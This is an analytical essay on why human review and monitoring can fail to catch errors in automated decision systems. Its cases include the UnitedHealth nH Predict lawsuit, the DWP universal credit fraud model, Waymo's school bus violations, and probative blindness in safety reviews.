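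The agency cannot use any of these experiments to set the catch rate in its safety case. The experiments were short and mostly used invented or selected cases, and the participants had no manager with a target to meet.

### Targets and the nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, is largely about such targets. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay and uses an algorithm called nH Predict. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the algorithm in a March 2023 article for STAT, a health news outlet (available on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six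 million patients to predict how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

An algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom. According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth physician had cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

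Gene Lokken's family and another family sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the days an algorithm predicted, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions, even if the patient needed more care. STAT's reporting also found this target and pressure on staff, according to *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the series.

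A 1% target would leave very little room for judgment. Suppose an employee looks after 100 patients whose predicted stays total 1,500 days. She may exceed that total by 15 days. One patient who needs two weeks more than the algorithm predicted would use almost all of that allowance, unless other patients leave earlier than predicted. She would have the information, time and competence to disagree with the algorithm, but she could rarely do so without missing the target.

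UnitedHealth's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies every allegation that it doesn't expressly admit. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how naviHealth works. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) deal with patients and nursing homes. They are allowed to approve care but not to deny it. If a coordinator can't determine whether care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who compares the patient's clinical information with Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. Coordinators use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help schedule case reviews.

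On this account, physicians decide independently of the algorithm, but the algorithm still influences when someone asks whether a patient should leave. This makes the timing of a denial hard to interpret. nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare patient with a broken leg, would need to stay until about 18 August 2020. A couple of days after that date, she received notice that payment had ended. The notice would have come at about the same time whether the algorithm made the decision or only set the date for a physician's honest review.

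Walter's case is stronger evidence because a physician cited the prediction as a reason. But it dates from June 2019, and her insurer was not UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began working on its plans only in July 2019.

Even if the physicians ignored the algorithm, a target for shorter stays could lead coordinators to refer more cases to them. Physicians who were as careful as before would then issue more wrong denials, because they would be reviewing more cases. The safety argument would therefore have to cover how the insurer evaluates coordinators as well as how physicians decide cases.

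In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. He kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith. The insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is mainly whether they actually made them. The court can decide this without finding out how accurate nH Predict is.

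The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, including whether it was "designed to supplant physician decision-making". The company must also produce documents on how it evaluated and paid its coordinators and physicians, going back to November 2017, and its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool. It does not have to produce the source code or the data. This selection is sensible for assessing a human safeguard, because the source code wouldn't show whether employees were free to disagree with the tool.

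The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding is serious, but it can't separate the algorithm's effect from the new contractor's. The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is weaker. As HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains, the figure in the complaint is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may well have had the strongest cases.

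Nobody has yet established whether the central allegations are true. The March order expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court had not certified a class by September 2026, when a *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the complaint in an older case, over the insurer Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. At that speed, a caseworker could confirm all 10,000 of the agency's recommended stops in less than three hours. A decision made that fast can still be right, because a clerk can see in a second that a required code is missing. But nobody can read a patient's records in that time, so a safety case could hardly count such a check as medical judgment. The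 allegation remains unproved. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of Cigna plans asked a California federal court in October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other measures. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like Article 9, these rules won't apply to the agency's model until December 2027.

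Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a caseworker can know all about it and still have only four minutes for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that it may also be difficult to prove she was biased in a particular case. To show that the system's output misled her, one has to know what she should have decided. For accuracy, overseers can use the performance the provider says to expect as a benchmark. But Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, and people disagree about what these require. In hiring, for example, it is unclear whether an employer's overseer must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias.

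The agency has the same difficulty with its pay rule. If the benchmark is past staff decisions, a caseworker who applies the rule has made no mistake, and nobody could accuse her of automation bias.

Under British data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has a significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. In judging whether human involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how much the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not set a minimum for how much time or information the reviewer must have.

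The agency would therefore rely on its caseworkers both to support its claim that the process is safe and to show that its decisions aren't solely automated, so that it doesn't owe claimants these extra protections. If the caseworkers in practice confirm every automated result, claimants lose the benefit of the check and may also lose the protections that should replace it, although they would normally keep their ordinary right of appeal. Organisations thus have a legal incentive to overstate the quality of their human review.

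Neither law directly addresses whether the reviewer would make the same mistake as the system. A caseworker with an hour for each file and full authority to overrule the system would seem a clear example of meaningful involvement, but she could still count income by calendar month, as the system does.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer more detailed conditions, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person in the process isn't enough. The person must monitor the system and be able to intervene. To monitor it, the overseer must have the relevant information available, be able to detect it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and the circumstances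 must allow a suitable action.

These conditions can be applied to the agency's two recurring problems.

| Condition | Outdated wage record | Four-weekly pay rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | No, unless staff fetch a newer record | Yes, the payslips show both paydays |
| The caseworker can detect it | Only if she sees the newer record in time | Yes, if she looks at the dates |
| She interprets it correctly | Probably, since a lost job is easy to understand | No, because the manual tells her to count both |
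| She is capable of acting | Yes, she may continue the payment | No, she may not depart from the rule |
| An action is feasible | Yes, she can check with the employer | Not for her, because only policy staff can change the rule |

Newer wage records would fix the first problem, but the second would remain even if every caseworker were excellent. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs, as the caseworker does. In systemic oversight, someone reviews many cases together and can change the system, the task or the organisation around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A safety case that mentions only the caseworker leaves out the systemic oversight needed to fix the pay rule, which requires someone who can see that stops cluster in months with two paydays and can get the rule changed.

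The framework also covers why good arrangements deteriorate. People are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Relying on AI can also erode the expertise they need to oversee it. At the agency, caseworkers who have only ever confirmed recommendations may struggle to assess a claim from scratch in five years, so a catch rate measured today will not stay valid indefinitely. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and can leave the overseer unfairly blamed for failures she could not have prevented.

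To see whether the framework was practical, its developers turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they noticed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other, which is useful to know before the system is used. But they did not measure whether using the template helped overseers catch more errors, and they acknowledge that testing whether oversight works is still an open problem.

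The agency can still run a better test by mixing files that an independent benefits lawyer has assessed into the ordinary workload, without telling the caseworkers which ones they are. The files should include months with two paydays, and the agency should count mistakes in both directions. If caseworkers catch 50% of the errors, the safety case should use that rate, and the agency will have to correct more of the errors before they reach the caseworkers.

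## What monitoring data can show about undetected errors

If caseworkers catch half of the model's errors, the other half reach claimants. The agency assumes in its safety case that somebody will then notice these errors through its quarterly report on complaints, overrides and appeals.

Real departments rely on much the same evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs universal credit in Britain, once told the government's social security advisers that it would monitor a policy on benefit deductions by looking at calls from claimants, complaints, parliamentary questions and feedback from outside groups. DWP was confident that this "comprehensive monitoring approach" would identify problems promptly. But the approach works only if someone outside the department notices a problem and raises it.

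### What the usual evidence leaves out

Caseworkers won't mention the four-weekly pay rule in incident reports, because they see nothing wrong with it. Claimants usually know even less. According to an article from the Legal Action Group, people often see only the final letter and never learn that software played a part in the decision. The supermarket worker can complain that her money has stopped, but the reason in her letter looks correct.

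Finding out more takes persistence. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent from 2020 to 2022 asking the Home Office about a tool that selects marriages to investigate as possible shams. In 2023 the charity learned that the tool now used six criteria instead of eight, but not when or why they had changed.

A low number of overrides may mean either that the model is nearly always right or that caseworkers have stopped opening the files.

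The overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, also doesn't show how many errors an agency makes. Suppose one agency wrongly stops 20 payments a year and another wrongly stops 1,000. At each agency, ten wronged claimants appeal and win, and ten claimants whose payments were correctly stopped appeal and lose. Both agencies then report 20 appeals and an overturn rate of 50%.

A drift alarm compares current figures, such as the number of stopped payments, with a baseline from an earlier period and alerts staff when the difference is too large, so it can detect errors that nobody has complained about. It works well for new errors, such as a supplier's overnight update that makes the model much stricter, but an error that was already in the baseline won't set it off.

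For example, the agency stops about 830 payments a month, and its alarm goes off if the number changes by more than 10%. If an error in the pay rule has always caused 100 of these stops, the alarm stays silent while the rule remains in force. It would go off if policy staff corrected the rule, because the number would fall by 12%.

### How much silence can prove

If an expert reassesses 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the incorrect decisions. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%.

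Suppose instead that the agency reassesses no decisions and waits for complaints. If only one wronged person in 100 reports the error, the chance that a given decision is both wrong and reported is *p*/100. The same calculation gives an upper bound on *p* of 3%, or 300 wrong decisions in 10,000. With 200 wrong decisions, the chance that nobody reports any of them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%.

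| Share of wronged people who report it | Upper bound on the error rate after 10,000 decisions and no reports |
|---|---|
| All | 0.03% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | 15% |

The last row is plausible. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 0.2% of patients who were denied care appealed, although that group includes any patients who were denied it correctly.

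The calculation assumes that decisions are wrong independently of one another, each with the same probability, and that the process doesn't change. The bound of 0.03% also assumes that the expert recognises every error. For the complaints, the calculation assumes that the agency knows the reporting rate, that each wronged person is equally likely to report and decides independently of the others, and that staff recognise every report as evidence of an error.

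Routine failures tend to violate the assumption that people report errors independently. If 200 people lose money because of the same rule, they all receive the same plausible letter, so they are likely to become suspicious together or not at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a local advice centre has heard of the problem. If it has, each person has a 2% chance of reporting the error, and otherwise nobody reports it. The average reporting rate is still 1%, but the chance of receiving no reports is 51%, compared with 13% if people reported independently.

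The agency also can't work out the reporting rate from its complaints, because they don't show how many wronged people never complained. It would have to find wronged people in some other way and ask whether they had contacted the agency.

### DWP's fraud model

Since 2021, DWP has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for universal credit advances, which are repayable payments that help people cover their bills until their first regular payment arrives. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, explains that the model followed a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog, on a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in about 18 months. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP has also piloted similar models for other parts of universal credit, including housing and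 self-employment.

The main public evidence about the model's effects is DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025. DWP gave out 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion. The model refers the requests it rates as riskiest to an employee, who reviews them and approves or refuses payment. DWP describes this human decision as the "ultimate safeguard".

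The arrangement is better than the invented agency's in one respect. DWP doesn't show employees the model's risk rating or tell them that the model referred the case, and it mixes in a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk. Employees therefore have no recommendation to defer to, which should reduce automation bias. The sample can also reveal some of the fraud the model misses.

But DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee who reviews it refuses the payment. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests, according to the department's transparency record for the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. If employees treat an innocent circumstance as suspicious, the model can learn to refer people in that circumstance. Employees will then refuse them, and DWP will count those referrals as correct. Nothing published shows that this has happened, but the fairness assessment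 couldn't detect it if it had.

The assessment does show which groups the model refers most often. A figure of 2 in the table means that people in that group are twice as likely to be referred as people in the comparison group. The comparison group is people aged 35 to 44 for the age groups and UK nationals for the last row.

| Group | Likelihood that the model refers a request | Likelihood that staff refuse a referred request |
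|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model refers people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often, although staff are much less likely to refuse them. Even if staff are always right, many more people in this group go through an unnecessary check. The extreme figure for people over 65 comes from only 0.1% of the data. Staff refuse referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate, which suggests the model is about equally accurate for both by DWP's measure. But honest non-UK nationals are more than twice as likely to go through a check.

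This does little harm to people whom staff then approve, since their median delay is one day. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment, but also that the model was working less well than expected for some groups and needed retraining.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the assessment. DWP uses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of claimants respond, and too few of the people the model had referred answered them. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The method would also miss an error that affects everyone equally, because it only compares groups.

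A lack of complaints doesn't show that no one was wrongly refused. People can appeal through the ordinary process, but someone short of money may instead apply again or wait for the first regular payment. If one wrongly refused person in 100 complained, even 200 wrong refusals could produce no complaints.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mentioned an earlier fairness analysis in its annual report but did not publish the results, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the charity later obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

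In early 2026, a parliamentary committee published a letter in which the head of DWP reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. DWP estimated all fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million a year, and credited most of the improvement since 2021 to its other controls. Trendall also found that the transparency record withholds information in 17 fields, on the grounds that disclosing it could help fraudsters.

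In the letter, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), DWP also admitted that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. It isn't clear why the random sample in the fairness assessment can't provide this figure. Without that figure, the department probably can't say how many refusals are wrong.

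### The Information Commissioner's inquiry

The ICO also looked into algorithms in the welfare system after people raised concerns. It found no evidence that the algorithms had harmed claimants or cost them money, according to Local Government Lawyer's *No evidence benefits claimants subjected to harms or financial detriment from use*. The ICO had consulted technical suppliers, DWP and 11 local authorities, choosing the authorities for their geographical spread and large benefits workloads.

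An inquiry like this can find out whether an authority has skipped human review, uses data it shouldn't have, or already knows about a pattern of complaints. The ICO's finding is therefore some evidence against crude and widely recognised problems. But the suppliers and authorities could only report errors they had recognised, and the article doesn't mention interviews with claimants or a reassessment of individual cases. The ICO said its "understanding" was that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision, which is a weaker claim than saying it had tested whether they catch errors.

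The number of authorities investigated matters too. If one authority in ten had a serious problem, a random selection of 11 would include none of those with the problem about 31% of the time, so even a perfect investigation could easily miss it. The ICO's selection wasn't random, but large authorities don't necessarily have the worst systems.

The ICO was reassured because many suppliers described their software as a simple algorithm that reduced administrative work, not as AI. That description is probably accurate, but a simple algorithm can still produce errors, as Robodebt's averaging rule did.

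Other bodies may then rely on such a finding. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by DWP's model. According to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it closed the matter in August after considering confidential information from DWP, DWP's fairness assessment, and reports by the ICO and the National Audit Office. DWP's information assured the IMA that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. That doesn't rule out a disparity, because other information about a claim can correlate with nationality, and the model did refer non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Several organisations have been reassured about the model, but apparently none independently reassessed a random sample of its cases.

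### Cameras on school buses

Someone other than the operator had a recording of Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of the taxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, this feature could cause a car waiting for a school bus to pass it, because the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

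The case became public through a video from Atlanta. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The news prompted the Austin school district to check the cameras on its buses. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the district's bus drivers hadn't reported any violations by Waymo cars (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

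By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one of them, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

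Waymo says it identified an event from 22 September through field monitoring, and that its engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. They could see an increase because the earlier software rarely behaved this way. The benefits agency has no such earlier period to compare with when it monitors its pay rule.

Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. Five of the 19 violations came after it assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Old software can't explain a violation on 1 December, because the updates were finished by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that a car that day passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for almost a minute.

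Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December over illegal school bus passing, although it had already installed the software update on all of them. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It also believed that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Another violation on 12 January 2026 happened differently, because the human safeguard gave the wrong answer. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

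In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the update failed. Waymo says it has significantly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

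Both statements are hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the period after the update is almost a year. If there were 20 incidents before and 40 after, two-thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to about 3.5. The actual total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo's figure is also incomplete, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and someone issues the ticket. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

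The cameras revealed errors because they didn't depend on a victim noticing them. The Austin school district could also judge the footage against state law, a standard that Waymo hadn't written. Even so, the district recognised the pattern only after the Atlanta case gave it a reason to look. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but Austin might have said something similar before it checked its footage.

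### Finding errors that nobody reports

A benefits office, which has no equivalent of the bus cameras, can draw a random sample of its decisions and have reviewers decide those cases again. The reviewers shouldn't see the model's recommendation or the caseworker's decision, and they should judge entitlement by the law and the purpose of the benefit, not by the manual. They also need to ask the claimant or her employer for current information.

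The same arithmetic gives the required sample size. To show that at most 1% of the stops still in force after eight weeks are wrong, which is roughly its limit of 100 people a year, the agency needs a sample of about 300 stops with no errors. A sample with one error would need about 475 stops, and a sample with two about 630. The agency must choose the size beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if it keeps adding files until the result looks good.

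Reviewing 475 files at two hours each would take one benefits lawyer more than half a year. The agency would also need a separate sample of continued payments to find people it wrongly pays. Experts also disagree with each other. If two lawyers reach different conclusions on 3% of files, a measured error rate of 1% doesn't mean much, so at least some files need a second opinion.

The agency can also use the sample to estimate what share of wronged people appeal. Suppose the sample includes 40 people whose payments the agency wrongly stopped, and eight of them had appealed. That is an appeal rate of about 20%, so 100 successful appeals would suggest about 500 wrongful stops. Because the estimate relies on only 40 people, the real number could be between about 280 and 1,100. Even at the low end of that range, most wrongful stops would not have led to a successful appeal.

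To find out why people don't appeal, the agency has to contact them. The people who are hardest to reach may be those who have suffered most, for example because they lost their home after the payment stopped. Suppose the agency reaches half of those in its sample and finds that it wrongly stopped the payments of 5% of them. The figure for the whole sample could be anything from 2.5% to 52.5%, because the agency doesn't know how many of the people it couldn't reach also lost their payments wrongly. Some people may also suspect that the caller is investigating them for fraud, so an independent advice centre might get better answers.

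Breaking down results by group can reveal an error that looks small on average. If the agency counted stopped payments by pay cycle and month, it would see that people with four-weekly pay lose theirs mostly in months with two paydays. This takes little work if the agency already has the data, but collecting more personal information intrudes on claimants' privacy, and many will decline to give it, as DWP found. Small groups also need larger samples. If only 50 of the reassessed files belong to people with four-weekly pay, their true error rate could still be about 6% even if analysts find no errors in those files. And if analysts compare 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about two false alarms even if the process treats everyone the same.

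Someone has to think of the right groups to examine in the monitoring data. A supermarket worker who never appealed could tell the agency about her pay cycle in a phone call.

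## Why assurance work can fail to change an organisation's beliefs

The safety case assumes that if someone at the agency makes that call, works out what the calendar-month rule does to people paid every four weeks and tells the director, she will change the rule or withdraw her signature. That doesn't always happen. Officials launched Robodebt, for example, despite written warnings. An organisation can also go ahead because nobody had a reason to stop, either because the safety work wasn't done or because it would have produced the same answer however dangerous the system was.

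### Safety work that nobody did

In the English health service, each piece of health software should have two safety case reports, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation that uses it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information law to ask all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (which plan local services) how many of these reports they had. Of the 239 organisations, 204 replied, and 178 gave the number of systems they used, which came to 14,747 in total. A product used by ten hospitals counts ten times, because each hospital has to assess it in its own setting.

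| Reports on file | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| User's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every system, and 16 had none. One said it doesn't ask for the manufacturer's report when it buys software because suppliers "should provide this by default". Another reviews its older systems only when someone redevelops them or after a serious incident.

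Oskrochi and colleagues disagree with a council of clinical safety officers, which had argued that systems that have run for years without trouble are probably less risky. They give good examples, including an error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator for heart disease risk, that went undiscovered for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

The survey counted documents, so a missing report may mean that nobody assessed the system or that somebody mislaid the file. Organisations also understood the question differently, with some trusts reporting three systems and others more than a thousand. At least two of the four authors disclose that they work in clinical safety consulting. None of this seems enough to account fully for a figure of 70%.

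According to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*, a 2026 follow-up paper covers 211 replies and gives the same 70.1%, but it revisits the 2025 survey, so it is apparently not independent confirmation. The paper adds staffing figures. The average trust has the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, many of whom also do clinical work. Trusts in the first paper averaged 107 systems, or about 82 per full-time officer, which leaves less than three working days a year for each system.

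Oskrochi and colleagues want regulators to enforce the standards, which would surely produce more reports but perhaps not much more knowledge. They did not judge the quality of the reports, but they mention safety cases that were barely adapted templates or were copied unchanged from another organisation. A trust could comply fully by copying all 107 of its reports without learning anything new about its own wards.

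### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, say that a safety activity shows probative blindness if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. They set three conditions: someone carried out a specific activity at a particular time, such as one failure analysis or one test; someone intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety; and the organisation's belief about safety did not change as a result. The organisation's belief here means that of its decision-makers, who are often not the people who do the analysis.

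The third condition is tricky because a good test of a safe system also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. The difference is that a good test would have changed those beliefs if the system had been dangerous. Rae and Alexander note that regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the agency's director is 80% sure that the process for stopping payments is safe, and it then passes a review. A safe process would pass 95% of the time, and a dangerous one would pass with probability *q*. Her probability that the process is safe should now be 0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × *q*).

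| Chance that a dangerous process passes (*q*) | How sure the director should be after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 80% |

In the last row, the review is worthless as evidence because safe and dangerous processes pass equally often. The director can't tell *q* from the report, which may look equally thorough in every row. She has probative blindness if she comes away 97% sure from a review that belongs in the third row. The exercise with planted errors is probably in the last row for the four-weekly pay rule, because the managers who planted the errors think the rule is correct.

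Neglect is different, because an activity that nobody performed can't give false confidence. Rae and Alexander also distinguish cases where the work makes people aware of a danger but they fail to act on it. They call this "neither blind nor safe", and the early legal advice on Robodebt fits the description.

Probative blindness is hard to distinguish from dishonesty. Someone who carries on after a bad test may sincerely believe the test was faulty, or may know that it wasn't. Rae and Alexander concede that actions alone can't show in hindsight which is true, so they assume that people acted reasonably on the beliefs they held. This assumption makes the research possible, but it also means their cases can't show that nobody lied.

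Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from an organisation's own standards. It develops over years, whereas probative blindness is a property of a single activity. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that those who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe. Each problem can make the other worse, because a series of uninformative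 reviews makes a departure look normal, and the next reviewer then expects to find nothing.

### Four accidents and the safety work before them

Rae and Alexander looked for probative blindness in the official reports on four accidents. They listed every safety activity the reports mentioned, then excluded those that were never performed, raised awareness without leading to effective action, were not meant as tests, or had no bearing on the accident. A surprising amount of diligent work remained.

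In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, and one of them caught fire on the ground in Boston. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, had driven a steel nail through a cell in 2006 and concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales relied on that conclusion in its risk analysis, Boeing relied on Thales, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's assessment. The apparent agreement of four organisations therefore rested on a single test. GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for defects, but the resolution was too coarse to show them.

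Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew had to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, where any rise would indicate a leak. The pressure rose on all three attempts. The crew decided that fluid around the pipe must be squeezing it, which they called a "bladder effect". They then repeated the test on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and counted it as a pass although the drill pipe was still at high pressure.

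The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. In a review before the previous shuttle flight, engineers had estimated a 1% chance of losing foam from the same spot. Investigators later put the chance at 10%. The engineers had left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the foam as flights with no loss, much as an agency might count claimants who never complained as satisfied.

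While Columbia was in orbit, a computer model indicated dangerous damage to the wing. The analysts believed that the model overestimated damage, and they judged the actual damage acceptable. They weren't confident about this, but their uncertainty was gradually lost as the result was reported up to the managers.

The last case is an Australian programme that subsidised home insulation in 2009 and 2010, during which four young installers died. Two of them were electrocuted while fastening foil with metal staples. Within weeks of the programme's announcement, industry representatives had told officials about similar deaths in New Zealand. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, but the resulting risk register left out workplace safety. The minister heard that there had been a "comprehensive risk assessment". Afterwards, the consultants said they had only run the process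 and the officials were the experts on the risks, while the officials said the consultants were the experts. Rae and Alexander suggest calling this "retrograde probative amnesia", because the assessment destroyed knowledge that people had before it began.

From these cases they draw seven conditions that make probative blindness likely:

1. People already believe that the system is safe. On the day of the explosion, Deepwater Horizon's crew celebrated seven years without a lost-time accident.
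2. The aim has shifted from safety to compliance.
3. The activity counts as a success if it finds no problems.
4. Managers want certainty, so doubts disappear from the summaries they read.
5. The team lacks the skills, the information or a suitable method.
6. The analysts are cut off from the people who design or run the system.
7. It would be hard to act on bad news, because the deadline is fixed or the finding would contradict an earlier approval.

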